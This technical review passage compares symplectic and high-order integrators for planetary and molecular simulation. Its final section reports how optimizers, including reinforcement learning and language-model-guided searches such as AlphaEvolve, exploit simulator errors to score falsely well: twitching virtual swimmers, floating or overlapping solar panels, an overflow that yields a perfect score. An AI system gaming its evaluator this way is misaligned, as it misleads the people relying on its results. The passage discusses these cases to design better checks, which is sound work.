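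Short tests can mislead too. Abbot and colleagues followed 1,000 massless copies of Mercury for a million years and found that steps of up to 9.1 days gave the right result. The 8.06-day step would pass that test, but it gave significantly different odds of Mercury becoming unstable over billions of years. They warn that even when these odds have converged, other quantities may not have.

Roundoff error can also be much larger in Mercury's orbit than in the total energy. WHFast, the program used for the fixed-step runs, normally rounds without bias, but in a test with only the Sun and Mercury, adding a simple correction for relativity brought back a steady energy drift. In the full solar system, the energy error still grew only as the square root of time. *Mercury's chaotic secular evolution as a subdiffusive process* (2023), which extends 1,000 of those runs to 40 billion years, gives errors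 after a trillion steps of about one part in a billion in the energy and one part in 100,000 in the size of an orbit. The orbital error is ten thousand times larger, though both are small enough for the statistics.

Later work still uses the same odds. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (2025) quotes 0.8 to 1%, and *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) about 1%. What the model includes may now matter more than the time step. A passing star that changes Neptune's orbit by about 0.1% can raise Mercury's risk tenfold. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* reports that including the Moon and the Sun's slight flattening makes the solar system more predictable over 100 million years, but leaves open whether they would change results over billions of years. Their effect on Mercury's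 odds is probably modest, because Laskar and Gastineau included both and got odds similar to those from Abbot's group, which included neither.

### Close encounters

The map relies on the pull between planets being much weaker than the Sun's. When two planets come close together, their pull on each other can exceed the Sun's, and applying it as a kick every few days is far too coarse. Shortening the step only for the encounter is risky because a symplectic integrator loses its long-term guarantee when the step keeps changing.

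SyMBA, which Martin Duncan, Harold Levison and Man Hoi Lee published in 1998, keeps the main step fixed and divides the force between two bodies into shells by distance. The outermost part acts once per main step. When the bodies come closer, the program adds shorter steps for the inner parts, much as a molecular simulation can calculate fast forces more often than slow ones. Rauch and Holman tested an early version of this approach. It took about 20% longer than the plain map when there were no close encounters, and up to 17 times longer when there were many. It also became unstable on very elongated orbits, and they fixed this by combining it with Mikkola's artificial time.

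John Chambers's MERCURY, published in 1999, is a hybrid code that moves part of the force from the kicks to the Kepler motion. If two planets with masses m₁ and m₂ are a distance d apart, the program splits their potential energy into

> −(1 − w) G m₁m₂/d in the kicks, and −w G m₁m₂/d in the Kepler part

where G is the gravitational constant and w is a switching function of the distance. It is 0 when the planets are far apart and rises to 1 as they approach. The two parts always add up to the full energy. When w is 0 for every pair, the program uses the fast Kepler formula. During an encounter that formula no longer applies, so a conventional integrator follows the planets concerned in small steps. MERCURIUS, in the REBOUND package, works in a similar way.

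Because the switching function w varies with distance, its slope adds to the force, so a sharp corner in w makes the force jump. Many programmers assumed that a jump at one or two distances was harmless because a simulation would almost never land exactly on them. Hernandez (2019), in *Should N-body integrators be symplectic everywhere in phase space?*, tested that assumption on a single body with an orbital eccentricity of 0.7, at 100 steps per orbit.

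One of his switching functions was a straight ramp with two corners, at distances of one and two times the orbit's average radius. The orbit crossed only the first corner, twice per revolution. The integrator was symplectic everywhere except at those two distances, yet over 1,000 orbits its energy error became erratic, and by 10,000 orbits the body had escaped. Stepping across a corner is enough to cause this, even if no step lands exactly on it. Making the step a hundred times shorter did not fix the problem. With a smoothly curved switching function, the energy showed no clear drift.

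This failure showed up in the energy only when the run was long enough. Over a single orbit, the energy curves for the different switching functions looked much alike. Molecular simulations that cut forces off abruptly fail for the same reason, and the fix in both cases is a smoother function.

The test exaggerates the danger for most planetary systems. Its body crossed a corner thousands of times, while two planets may come close to each other only occasionally, and the jump was as large as the central body's whole attraction at that distance. In another test, Hernandez found that a small enough jump caused no detectable drift. He also found that even a perfectly smooth function caused drift if it changed too abruptly for the step to resolve.

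Hybrid codes have another weakness that a better switching function can't remove. At the start of each step, the program has to predict whether two bodies will come close before the step ends, and no prediction is completely reliable. If the program misses an encounter, it uses the Kepler formula where the formula doesn't apply.

*Switching integrators reversibly in the astrophysical N-body problem* (2023) describes a different approach, in which the switch is abrupt but time-reversible. After each step, the program checks whether the end of the step would have led to the same choice of integrator as the start, and repeats the step if necessary. Over 1,000 orbits with an eccentricity of 0.9, the energy errors were about a hundred times smaller than with ordinary switching. The errors in the orbit's size and shape also stayed much smaller over a million orbits. TRACE, a more recent hybrid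 code in REBOUND, uses this kind of switching.

### Checking more than energy

Rein and colleagues recommend repeating a simulation with different timesteps and integrators and comparing the quantities under study. For the long-term evolution of the solar system, these include the precession rates. If orbits may become very elongated, Wisdom's rule gives a cautious timestep to compare against. For a question about probabilities, the useful comparison is between whole ensembles large enough to detect a difference that would matter.

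Hippke (2026), in *Mean-element Parareal*, sets out a more complete list of checks for a new way to run the map on many processors at once. The method divides a long simulation into slices of about 1,000 years, calculates several slices at the same time, and repeatedly corrects the places where they join. It follows the eight planets for five billion years in 52 minutes on 64 processor cores. Comparing its final positions with those of an ordinary run would be pointless, because two ordinary runs that differ only in roundoff become unrelated within about 100 million years. Hippke instead requires four things of a valid run:

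1. The energy has no systematic drift.
2. The errors in energy and angular momentum are no larger than in an ordinary run.
3. The precession rates agree with an ordinary run to within the error caused by its time step.
4. The long-term statistics are the same, especially how often Mercury's orbit becomes very elongated.

These checks can detect errors from splitting up the calculation, but not errors that both runs share because they use the same step. Hippke uses a six-day step with a symplectic corrector, but the corrector does not improve the inner planets' precession. Six days is between the 3.16-day step that gave consistent odds for Mercury and the 8.06-day step that did not, so a study of Mercury's stability would still need an ensemble with a shorter step for comparison.

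## When do specialists still choose a non-symplectic method?

Astronomers still choose non-symplectic integrators when they need exact planetary positions, when bodies pass close to one another, and when forces such as tides remove energy from the orbits. In molecular dynamics, predictor–correctors have a smaller role, mainly in simulations whose forces depend on more than the atoms' positions. Non-symplectic methods usually have some energy drift in principle, but a high-order method can make it smaller than the rounding error.

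### Making truncation error smaller than roundoff

Double precision limits the accuracy of a stored position to about one part in 10¹⁶. If the accumulated truncation error stays below that level for a whole run, only roundoff error remains. With unbiased rounding, the energy error then grows only as the square root of time (Brouwer's law), and making the integrator symplectic would not improve on this.

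High order makes the strategy practical. *IAS15* (Rein and Spiegel, 2014) describes a 15th-order integrator whose truncation error per step shrinks as the 16th power of the step size. On a circular orbit, a step of 0.3 orbital periods brings the error per step down to the last stored digit. These errors add up over ten billion orbits, so each one has to be about 10¹² times smaller still. A step six times shorter is enough, because 6¹⁶ is about 3 × 10¹². The Verlet method's error per step shrinks only as the cube of the step size, so the same improvement would take steps 10,000 times shorter, and the extra steps would add more roundoff error.

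IAS15 approximates each body's acceleration during a step by a polynomial in time. It integrates the polynomial once to get the velocity and twice to get the position. To find the coefficients, it needs the accelerations at the start of the step and at seven unevenly spaced later moments. The later accelerations depend on positions it has not yet computed, so the program estimates the coefficients from the previous step, calculates the forces at the resulting positions and corrects the estimate. Two rounds are usually enough, so each step takes about fifteen force evaluations.

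IAS15 also sets its step size automatically. If the polynomial's last term is larger than a billionth of the acceleration, the program repeats the calculation with a shorter step. Changing the step size does no harm here, because IAS15 has no shadow Hamiltonian to preserve. Rein and Spiegel found that varying the step slightly made the rounding errors more random. They reduced roundoff further with compensated summation, which tracks the digits lost when a program adds a small change to a large position.

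Twenty runs with the non-symplectic integrator IAS15 followed the outer planets for a billion orbits of Jupiter, or 12 billion years. The typical energy error grew as the square root of time, with no visible steady drift. In shorter tests of 100 Jupiter orbits, IAS15 was faster than the Wisdom–Holman map when the energy had to be accurate to one part in a million or better. When the map used symplectic correctors, IAS15 was faster only if the required accuracy was about one part in a hundred million or better. At lower accuracy, the map was faster.

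Rein and Spiegel conclude that IAS15 preserves symplecticity better than the nominally symplectic integrators they tested, but those were older programs with biased rounding, a flaw that WHFast corrected a year later. IAS15's more lasting advantage is that it can handle problems that the map cannot. In a test with 100 comets on very elongated orbits, it shortened its step at every encounter with Jupiter and kept the problem's conserved quantity accurate to about one part in 10¹⁴. It also handled three stars of equal mass, which have no dominant central body for the map's Kepler orbits.

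### The Störmer method with shorter steps

Ten years earlier, *Brouwer's Law* (Grazier, Newman and colleagues, 2004) had applied the same strategy to the 13th-order Störmer method, using a step short enough to keep truncation error below the last stored digit. Sussman and Wisdom, working on the Digital Orrery, had instead searched for a step size that happened to keep the error small.

They found the right step length by simulating a single planet on an orbit like Jupiter's. As they shortened the step, the error in the planet's longitude fell roughly as the 11th power of the step length, until there were about a thousand steps per orbit. With even shorter steps, roundoff made the error rise slowly. For the outer planets they chose a step of four days, about an eighth of the Orrery's step.

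Grazier and colleagues also rearranged the arithmetic to reduce rounding error. The weights in Störmer's formula are large and alternate in sign, so adding the terms directly can lose four or more digits. They instead used differences between successive accelerations, which have smaller weights, and added the smallest terms first. They replaced 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ with a leapfrog-style velocity for the same reason.

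In a companion study, Grazier and colleagues simulated the four giant planets from sixteen starting points, running each simulation about 400 million years in one direction and then back. The typical error on return was at most 0.019 radians, or about one degree, for every planet. They extrapolated this to less than two degrees after a billion years.

This accuracy takes a lot of computation. A four-day step requires about 1,080 force evaluations per orbit of Jupiter. IAS15 requires roughly 1,500, with about a hundred steps per orbit and fifteen evaluations per step. The Wisdom–Holman map, with the one-year step used in 1991, requires twelve, although it also has to solve Kepler's equation for every planet at each step.

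### Are the giant planets chaotic?

The errors in these forward-and-back runs grew only as a power of time. Chaos would have made them grow exponentially, so Grazier's group concluded that the outer solar system, apart from Pluto, was probably not chaotic. In their paper on the method, they made the stronger claim that the chaos is absent once the step is small enough. If so, the chaos that Sussman and Wisdom reported for the giant planets in 1992 was a numerical error.

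But Murray and Holman (1999), in *The Origin of Chaos in the Outer Solar System*, attributed the chaos to a physical cause, resonances that involve three planets at once. They compared pairs of simulations in which Uranus's starting positions differed by 1.5 millimetres and confirmed that the planets' motion was chaotic. According to *Surfing on the Edge* (2007), they considered the measurement errors in the planets' positions too small to affect this conclusion.

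Hayes (2008), in *Is the Outer Solar System Chaotic?*, ran identical starting positions through three very different integrators: the Wisdom–Holman map, the Störmer code from Grazier's group, and a 27th-order method with nineteen-digit arithmetic. With steps of 16 days or more, the map gave inconsistent Lyapunov times for the same starting positions, so the concern about long steps was justified. With steps of eight days or less, all three integrators agreed, and some orbits were still chaotic.

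The planets' exact starting positions determined whether their orbits were chaotic. Astronomers knew the outer planets' positions to a few parts in ten million, and Hayes chose 31 sets of positions within that uncertainty. Over 200 million years, 21 sets led to chaotic motion and 10 to motion that looked regular. After a billion years, fewer than 10% still looked regular. In one example, enlarging Uranus's orbit by 300 km gave regular motion over 200 million years, while enlarging it by 600 km gave chaos with a Lyapunov time of about 12 million years.

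These results show that shorter steps alone don't remove the chaos, but they don't fully explain why Grazier's group found none. If seven starting points in ten are chaotic, the chance that sixteen independent ones would all look regular is less than one in a hundred million. The two samples probably differed systematically, perhaps because of how the researchers replaced the inner planets. Hayes adjusted the Sun's mass, position and momentum to account for them, while Grazier and colleagues mention only the mass.

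### Planetary positions for spacecraft

An ephemeris is a table of the positions of the planets and the Moon over time. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) produces the best-known series. In *Numerical Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides*, Standish lists spacecraft navigation, the analysis of astronomical observations and tests of theories of gravity among its uses. All of these depend on accurate positions.

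JPL calculates the orbits numerically and adjusts the starting positions and other quantities until the results fit observations. According to Folkner, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431*, the resulting orbits of the inner planets are accurate to within a kilometre, which is less than seven parts in a billion of the Earth's distance from the Sun. The positions of Jupiter and Saturn are accurate to tens of kilometres, and those of Uranus, Neptune and Pluto to several thousand. Park, Folkner and colleagues (2021), in *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441*, used the same general approach with seven more years of data, including radio measurements from the Juno spacecraft that made Jupiter's calculated orbit much more accurate.

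For DE405, an earlier ephemeris in the series, JPL used an Adams method, a multistep predictor-corrector that adjusts its order and step size as it runs. Energy drift has little time to build up over the span of an ephemeris. DE430 covers the years 1550 to 2650, and its longer companion, DE431, covers about 30,000 years. DE431 would take fewer than 180 million steps even with the 90-minute step that some planetary calculations use with a 13th-order Adams method. Simulations of planetary stability can take a thousand times as many steps.

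The physical model is another reason to use a general-purpose integrator. DE430 includes 343 asteroids, the Moon's rotation, and friction between the Moon's liquid core and the solid rock around it. The friction term improves the fit to laser measurements of the Moon's distance, but it damps small errors in the core's motion as time moves forward and therefore amplifies them when the program runs backward. Folkner and colleagues left it out of DE431 for this reason and accepted a slightly less accurate lunar orbit near the present. A symplectic integrator could not have solved this problem because it comes from the equations.

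### A test over 200 Lyapunov times

No integrator can follow a chaotic orbit exactly for long, so *Are long-term N-body simulations reliable?* (Hernandez, Hadden and Makino, 2020) examines whether symplectic integrators at least give better statistics.

They simulated a star, a planet of about ten Earth masses and a massless particle on a slightly smaller orbit. The particle's motion was chaotic, but a conserved quantity called the Jacobi constant kept it from coming too close to the planet. They used 1,001 starting positions, each 10⁻¹⁴ units from the next, and followed each for 3,000 orbits of the planet, or about 200 Lyapunov times. They ignored the first half of each run because an error in the sixteenth digit grows to full size in about 36 Lyapunov times, so by the halfway point the particle's exact starting position no longer mattered.

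From the second half they measured how often the particle's orbit had each size. The true orbit avoids certain sizes, because stable resonances with the planet create islands of regular motion that a chaotic orbit can't enter. The simulated distribution had gaps at these resonances, and their widths mostly agreed with theory.

The table compares five symplectic runs against a Runge–Kutta method with an adaptive step. The differences are median distances from the distribution that Laskar and Robutel's method gave with a step of 0.01, so smaller is better. Steps are in orbits of the planet, and times are in arbitrary units.

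| Integrator | Step | Computing time per run | Difference with 1,001 starts | Difference with 10,001 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runge–Kutta | variable | 32 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Wisdom–Holman map | 0.01 | 23 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Wisdom–Holman map | 0.05 | 4.7 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Map with corrector | 0.01 | about 23 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Map with corrector | 0.05 | about 4.7 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Laskar and Robutel's method | 0.05 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

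The Runge–Kutta method did as well as the symplectic integrators, but the map with the longer step was about seven times faster. Using more starting positions improved the statistics far more than using a better integrator. Most of the differences shrank roughly with the inverse square root of the number of runs, as expected from chance alone.

The map with a corrector and the longer step was the exception. Its statistics did not improve with ten times as many runs, even though its median error in the Jacobi constant was smaller than the plain map's. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the corrector slightly shifted the Jacobi constant, so that the runs gave the statistics of a slightly different system.

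With steps of 0.15 or 0.2, all the symplectic integrators gave distorted distributions and put more than a hundred particles in each set on escape orbits. The longest step that worked for the plain map was about 0.05, which matches Wisdom's rule of sixteen steps per effective period at closest approach.

Paul Channell and Clint Scovel had argued in 1990 that symplectic integrators are better even in chaotic regions, because they keep chaotic orbits out of the islands of regular motion. A symplectic map has islands close to the true ones, and a chaotic orbit can't cross their borders. With an integrator that drifts, the orbit might cross. In the test for this failure, the Runge–Kutta orbits also stayed out of the islands.

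But 3,000 orbits may be too few for the drift to matter. In the inner solar system, 200 Lyapunov times is about a billion years, or four billion orbits of Mercury. Truncation error builds up with the number of orbits, so a Runge–Kutta method that passes the test could still fail over that many. The typical error in the Jacobi constant was already growing as t^(3/2) with Runge–Kutta, compared with the square root of time for the symplectic integrators at a step of 0.05 and no noticeable growth at 0.01. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the Runge–Kutta error might become important in longer runs, and suggest a conventional method with truncation error below roundoff, such as IAS15.

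The system was also very simple, with a single planet and all motion in one plane. With the particle's orbit tilted by two degrees, the integrators already gave noticeably different statistics at a step of 0.05. The reference distribution came from another symplectic integrator, so the test could not reveal an error common to all the methods. The match with the theoretical resonance widths makes a large shared error unlikely. The test shows that reliable statistics do not always require a symplectic integrator, but it does not show that drift is harmless over billions of orbits.

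### Tides, drag and relativity

Tides and gas drag remove energy from an orbit, so the true motion doesn't preserve phase-space areas as a symplectic integrator does. IAS15, a non-symplectic method, can include these forces directly. For long runs with weak dissipation, however, astronomers often keep the Wisdom–Holman map and add the force as an extra part of each step.

Tamayo, Rein and colleagues (2019), in *REBOUNDx*, worked out when this is safe and released a library of extra forces for the REBOUND package. Applying two kinds of motion in turn introduces an error whose size depends on how much their order matters, whether or not the motions conserve energy. Several advantages of the map therefore survive when one of the motions is dissipative. For example, symplectic correctors work equally well in weakly dissipative systems.

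Forces that depend on velocity but conserve energy, such as the correction for general relativity, are riskier to add than dissipative forces. Tamayo and colleagues found that earlier methods for adding extra forces worked well for dissipation but gave qualitatively wrong results for these energy-conserving forces.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an extra force only turns a body's velocity, at a rate Ω, without changing its speed. If the program calculates the force at the start of a kick and holds it fixed for a time h, it adds a small velocity at right angles to the old one. The new speed is then slightly too high:

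> v²_new = (1 + Ω²h²) v²_old

With Ωh = 0.001, the numerical error in the turning force falsely increases the kinetic energy by one part in a million at each step, or by a factor of 2.7 after a million steps. For a drag force of rate γ, the same shortcut multiplies the velocity by 1 − γh instead of e^(−γh). If γh is 0.001, the computed drag, which removes energy anyway, is only 0.05% too strong. Calculating the velocity change during the kick more accurately fixes the false energy gain.

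### Predictor–correctors in molecular dynamics

Molecular simulators face a similar difficulty with some thermostats. The Nosé–Hoover thermostat, for example, adds a friction term that can speed atoms up as well as slow them down. The force then depends on the velocity at the same instant, which the Verlet method has not yet calculated. *Time-Reversible Velocity Predictors for Verlet Integration with Velocity-Dependent Right-Hand Side* (2011) proposes predicting that velocity and keeping Verlet for the rest of the step. It gives a series of prediction formulas with progressively smaller errors in time-reversibility.

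Predictors are also useful for polarizable molecules, whose electrons shift in response to the electric field around them. Each shift changes the field at every other molecule, so a program normally has to repeat the field calculation until the shifts are consistent. *Time-reversible always stable predictor-corrector method for molecular dynamics of polarizable molecules* describes a method that needs only one field calculation per step. The program predicts the shifts from earlier steps and blends the prediction with the newly calculated values. For a predictor of length n, the error in time-reversibility shrinks as the step size to the power 2n − 1, so a longer predictor can reduce the energy drift without further field calculations.

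In 2019 researchers modified Gear's methods. The standard versions gain energy when simulating a spring because they are not time-reversible. The new versions keep the predictor–corrector structure, but their correction coefficients are chosen to make the steps more nearly reversible while keeping them as stable as possible. The researchers used a spring to work out these coefficients, then tested the methods on two orbiting bodies and three simple systems of atoms. The methods conserved energy well and gave more accurate values for the measured properties than Verlet did.

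The gains were smaller in the kinds of simulation most users run. The improvement over Verlet was moderate with a Nosé–Hoover thermostat, and there was none with fixed bond lengths. *From predictors and SHAKE toward unified integration scheme for molecular dynamics* (Janek, 2025) presents a single framework for Verlet-based and higher-order methods. The Verlet-based versions agreed very well with conventional integrators, and higher order was useful only for particular tasks.

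## What does this experience suggest for simulators that AI optimizers will search?

A chemist usually starts a simulation from a typical arrangement of atoms, and an astronomer starts from the measured positions of the planets. Neither picks a starting point for the result it will give. Optimizers such as evolution, reinforcement learning and trajectory optimization instead try many designs, controls or timings in a simulator and keep the ones that score best. If a numerical error raises the score of a few inputs, the optimizer is likely to end up with those.

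A simulator that is accurate on average can still give an optimizer a false result. An error that affects one starting point in a million will rarely affect a chemist's work, but a search through ten million designs would encounter it about ten times, and if the error is large, those ten designs would top the ranking.

### Energy from twitching and vibrating

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them on how well they swam, walked or jumped. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers, reports that his simulator first used a simple Euler method. This worked well for typical movements, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast. The integration errors added up to "free energy", which drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic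 speeds.

For the spring in the first section, each Euler step multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h², so the energy grows at a relative rate of about ω²h. A part that moves back and forth ten times as fast therefore gains energy a hundred times as fast. The spring is only a rough guide to the swimmers, which had muscles and moved through water that resisted them, but it suggests why fast twitching helped them.

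By the time Sims published the system in 1994, it used a Runge–Kutta method that adapted its step size to the estimated error. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak, and even roundoff error.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and evolution produced robots with only a few. During the longer steps, the bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back up, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To stop this, the researchers raised the minimum robot size, increased the damping at the ground and changed how the simulator set the time step.

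Lehman and colleagues selected their stories from 90 submissions. The stories are good evidence that search finds errors in many different simulators, but they can't show how often this happens, because researchers had little reason to write in about simulators that worked.

### Controls that make the integrator fail

Engineers use trajectory optimization to find the best way to steer a vehicle. To keep the search affordable, the program often advances the vehicle in a few long steps. Harzer, De Schutter and Diehl (2025), in *Integration Error Regularization in Direct Optimal Control using Embedded Runge Kutta Methods*, show how this can go wrong with a very small example. A quantity x starts at 1 and decays at the rate ux. The optimizer chooses a constant u between 0 and 30 to make x as large as possible at time 1. The exact final value is e^(−u), so the best choice is u = 0, which means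 no decay at all. A single RK4 step of length 1 gives instead

> x = 1 − u + u²/2 − u³/6 + u⁴/24

At u = 30 this formula gives 29,671, while the true value is about 10⁻¹³. Fast decay therefore makes the integrator fail in a way that looks like an enormous success.

Harzer and colleagues also tried a single step of an eighth-order Gauss–Legendre method, which belongs to a symplectic family. When they started the search at u = 10, it moved away from the correct answer and stopped at the upper limit, u = 30, because the method's formula gives x = 0.27 there. That is worse than the correct answer of 1 but better than the 0.02 at the starting point. Being symplectic didn't help, because decay is not Hamiltonian motion and the step was far too long.

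Harzer and colleagues' more realistic case is a hang glider that must fly as far as possible over a rising air current while descending from 1,000 metres to 900. With a second-order method and 30 steps, the optimizer moved the control abruptly because the resulting integration errors improved the computed score. An accurate simulation with the same controls showed a completely different flight. They cite a textbook's warning that an optimization algorithm will find the flaw in a badly formulated problem.

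Sharma, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Transcription-Induced Failure Modes in 6-DOF Rocket Landing Trajectory Optimization*, compared fourteen integrators on a simulated rocket landing, with only fourteen steps for the whole descent. The optimizer reported converging to an optimal trajectory with every integrator. They then checked whether each trajectory was the best solution known, and whether an accurate integrator, given the same controls, brought the rocket to the same place. When the aim was to save fuel, seven of the fourteen integrators passed both checks.

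Next they looked for landings that would maximize truncation errors. Calculating such landings directly took too long, so they set the optimizer to maximize fuel use instead, which forces violent manoeuvres. On their measure of how hard a trajectory is to integrate, these landings reached 78 to 91% of the maximum, while the fuel-saving ones reached at most 5%. Only three integrators passed both checks this time.

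The fuel-saving results show that an optimizer doesn't always move towards numerical error. Saving fuel favours gentle flight, which is easy to integrate. The risk of an optimizer exploiting numerical error is greatest when the score rewards abrupt or extreme motion, as it did for the hang glider and Sims's swimmers.

### Gaps between the points a program checks

Recent searches with language models have exploited other kinds of discretization. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model write and revise programs that generate solar-panel structures. An optics simulator scored each structure on the energy it would collect in a day. The first top-scoring structures were about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air.

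After a coding agent added a rule against floating panels, the search produced stacks of overlapping slivers less than a millimetre across. The simulator traced light rays at discrete intervals, and with gaps this small it did not treat the slivers as solid. Rays passed through the slivers, which cast no shadows, so the simulator counted the same sunlight several times. Brenner and colleagues patched the program again and repeated the search. Among the remaining designs with the same panel area as a human-designed open cube, the best collected 2.9% more energy than the cube.

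*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a similar "cheating phenomenon" with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by evolution. One cause was a check that tested only separate points when a condition, such as a function being positive, had to hold over a whole range. A function can pass such a test and still be negative between the points.

Learned simulators have gaps where their training data have gaps. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes networks trained on 10,000 recorded moments of a four-legged robot walking that included no falls. The networks predicted held-out recordings accurately. Controllers trained in them by reinforcement learning fell in at most 0.2% of simulated trials, but in all 80 trials outside the learned simulators. In simulation, these controllers had strayed about seven times as far from the training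 data as a controller that worked. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), also concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a learned simulator is safe to use.

### A hundredfold gain from a bounded error

A symplectic integrator can give an optimizer false energy even while its error stays bounded. For a unit mass on a spring of frequency ω, velocity Verlet with step h conserves

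> p² + (1 − ω²h²/4) ω²q²

while the true energy is half of p² + ω²q². Suppose the mass starts at the spring's rest position, so that all its energy is kinetic. By the time its momentum has fallen to zero, the energy has grown by a factor of

> 1/(1 − ω²h²/4)

| ωh | Upper limit on the energy, as a multiple of the starting energy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0025 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 |
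| 1.9 | 10 |
| 1.99 | 100 |
| 1.999 | 1,000 |

Molecular simulators usually keep ωh at about 0.5 or below, where the energy error is at most 7%. The error stays bounded however long the run, but the bound grows as ωh approaches 2. An optimizer that can choose the spring's stiffness, and scores designs on stored energy, can therefore raise its score by pushing ωh towards 2. At 1.99, the energy is 4.9 times its starting value after one step, 52 times after four and 100 times after eight. The mass also swings ten times as far as its true energy would allow. By the sixteenth step the energy has fallen back to 1.4 times its starting value, and the cycle repeats.

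If the design can also change during the run, it can keep the false energy. It could use a catch to hold the spring at the eighth step, then attach a mass 100 times heavier. For the new mass, ωh is only 0.199, so Verlet integrates the motion accurately, and the mass flies off with nearly 100 times the energy that went in. Changing the mass replaces one shadow Hamiltonian with another, just as changing the step does. An optimizer can time such changes for the largest gain, whereas in a molecular simulation they come at moments unrelated to any goal.

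### Building conservation in

Where the true motion has a Hamiltonian, it makes sense to use a symplectic integrator and to derive learned forces from an energy. The symplectic integrator removes the steady energy gain that Euler's method gives to anything that oscillates. Deriving learned forces from an energy may matter even more in an optimized design than in a liquid. Atoms in a liquid rarely repeat a closed path, and most of the work done by non-conservative forces cancels, but an optimizer could find the loop that gains the most energy and send a particle around it repeatedly.

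The rocket tests provide the main objection. The implicit midpoint rule, which is symplectic but only second-order accurate, failed even when the aim was to save fuel. A sixth-order Runge–Kutta method passed all the tests, though it is not symplectic. With so few steps, second-order accuracy was not enough, regardless of what the integrator conserved.

Conservation did help among the more accurate methods. A program typically stores a rocket's orientation as four numbers whose squares must add up to 1, and symplectic Runge–Kutta methods keep this sum exact apart from roundoff. The other two integrators that passed the harder test were Gauss–Legendre methods of this type. With the fourth-order Lobatto IIIA method, the square root of the sum drifted by about one part in 10,000, which was enough to lead the optimizer to a worse solution. When Sharma and colleagues reset the sum to 1 after each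 step, the optimizer found the best known solution. The same fix did not work for the standard fourth- and fifth-order Runge–Kutta methods because their truncation errors were too large.

Another objection comes from Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*. They trained networks to predict the motion of Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum that is a standard test for reinforcement learning. Penalizing violations of the physical constraints made the violations smaller but did not improve long predictions. A penalty only discourages violations, while a force derived from an energy is conservative by design, so this result is weak evidence about the stronger approach.

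### Checking more than energy

An energy check takes little computation and would have exposed the twitching swimmers, the vibrating robots and the overstiff spring. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael show that such checks can also locate a fault. They put fifteen deliberate errors into simulators and tested each physical constraint and conserved quantity separately, which let them identify the one each error violated. They also compared 350 pairs of software releases and found no changes in the dynamics, although energy drift in Acrobot's integrator limited how closely they could check that simulator.

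A simulator must pass these tests, but they don't catch every error. One of the methods compares exact constraints, such as the fixed length of a rod, in two simulators. It can't detect a wrong step size, because that leaves the constraints unchanged. Energy checks can also miss errors, as with Mercury's precession and the cancelling drifts in the ubiquitin tests.

Errors that cancel are a particular risk in a search. If the score penalizes energy error, the optimizer may select inputs whose errors cancel over inputs with small errors. Sussman and Wisdom did something similar by hand when they tuned the Digital Orrery's step to 32.7 days, which is why their separate check of the planets' positions was important. A search therefore needs at least one check that is not part of the score.

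### Keeping the step out of reach

Cheney's robots could lengthen the simulator's step by becoming smaller. Fixing the step h, or letting an error estimate set it, removes the design's direct influence, but a fixed step can still be too long if the optimizer raises the frequency ω. In the spring example, keeping the false energy gain below 1% requires ωh to stay below about 0.2, or at least 32 steps per oscillation. A simulator could enforce this by rejecting designs that are too stiff or by shortening the step for the whole run.

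Some astronomers have instead let an AI system choose the time step. *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Time-Stepping in the Chaotic Gravitational Three-Body Problem* (2025) describes an algorithm that does this during a simulation of three bodies. Its reward depends on energy error and computing time, not on where the bodies end up, so this is much safer than letting a robot's design affect the step. But the algorithm is trained to reduce energy error, a measure with the weaknesses described above.

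Even then, one bad choice can spoil a run. *ReLaTS* (2026) applies the idea to systems with several scales of motion and reports that a wrong step can make the energy error jump. Its program therefore compares the error before and after each step and, if the error has risen too much, repeats the step with a smaller size, up to four times. In runs where the learned choices alone had caused a jump, this brought the final error close to that of the most accurate fixed step, in less computing time. The optimizer can choose the step here because a simple rule that it cannot change can overrule its choice.

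Harzer and colleagues suggest a different compromise, which leaves the controls free but adds a penalty for estimated integration error. The program calculates each step in two ways from the same force evaluations and treats the difference as the error. For the hang glider, this made the fast integrator's results match an accurate simulation. Each iteration took a third as long as with a more accurate integrator, and the score was about 3% worse. But the estimate describes the less accurate of the two calculations, and if both are wrong in the same way, the penalty may not rule out the false solution.

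### Repeating the winning run

Researchers became more confident that Pluto's orbit is chaotic when a second integrator, run with a different step on a different computer, gave the same result. Checking with a different step also works well on the spring. Halving the step reduces ωh from 1.99 to 0.995, and the largest possible energy gain falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1.33. Only the winning designs need to be rerun. In a search of 200 designs, rerunning the best one with a step ten times shorter adds about 5% to the computation.

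Checking a result in a different number format matters too. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some of them produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, and zero force earned a perfect score. Repeating the run in the same format would have given the same score. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a strict check of this kind. After AlphaEvolve improved a bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices, a separate program converted the solution to exact fractions. It recalculated everything without roundoff and replaced each logarithm with a fraction that erred on the safe side.

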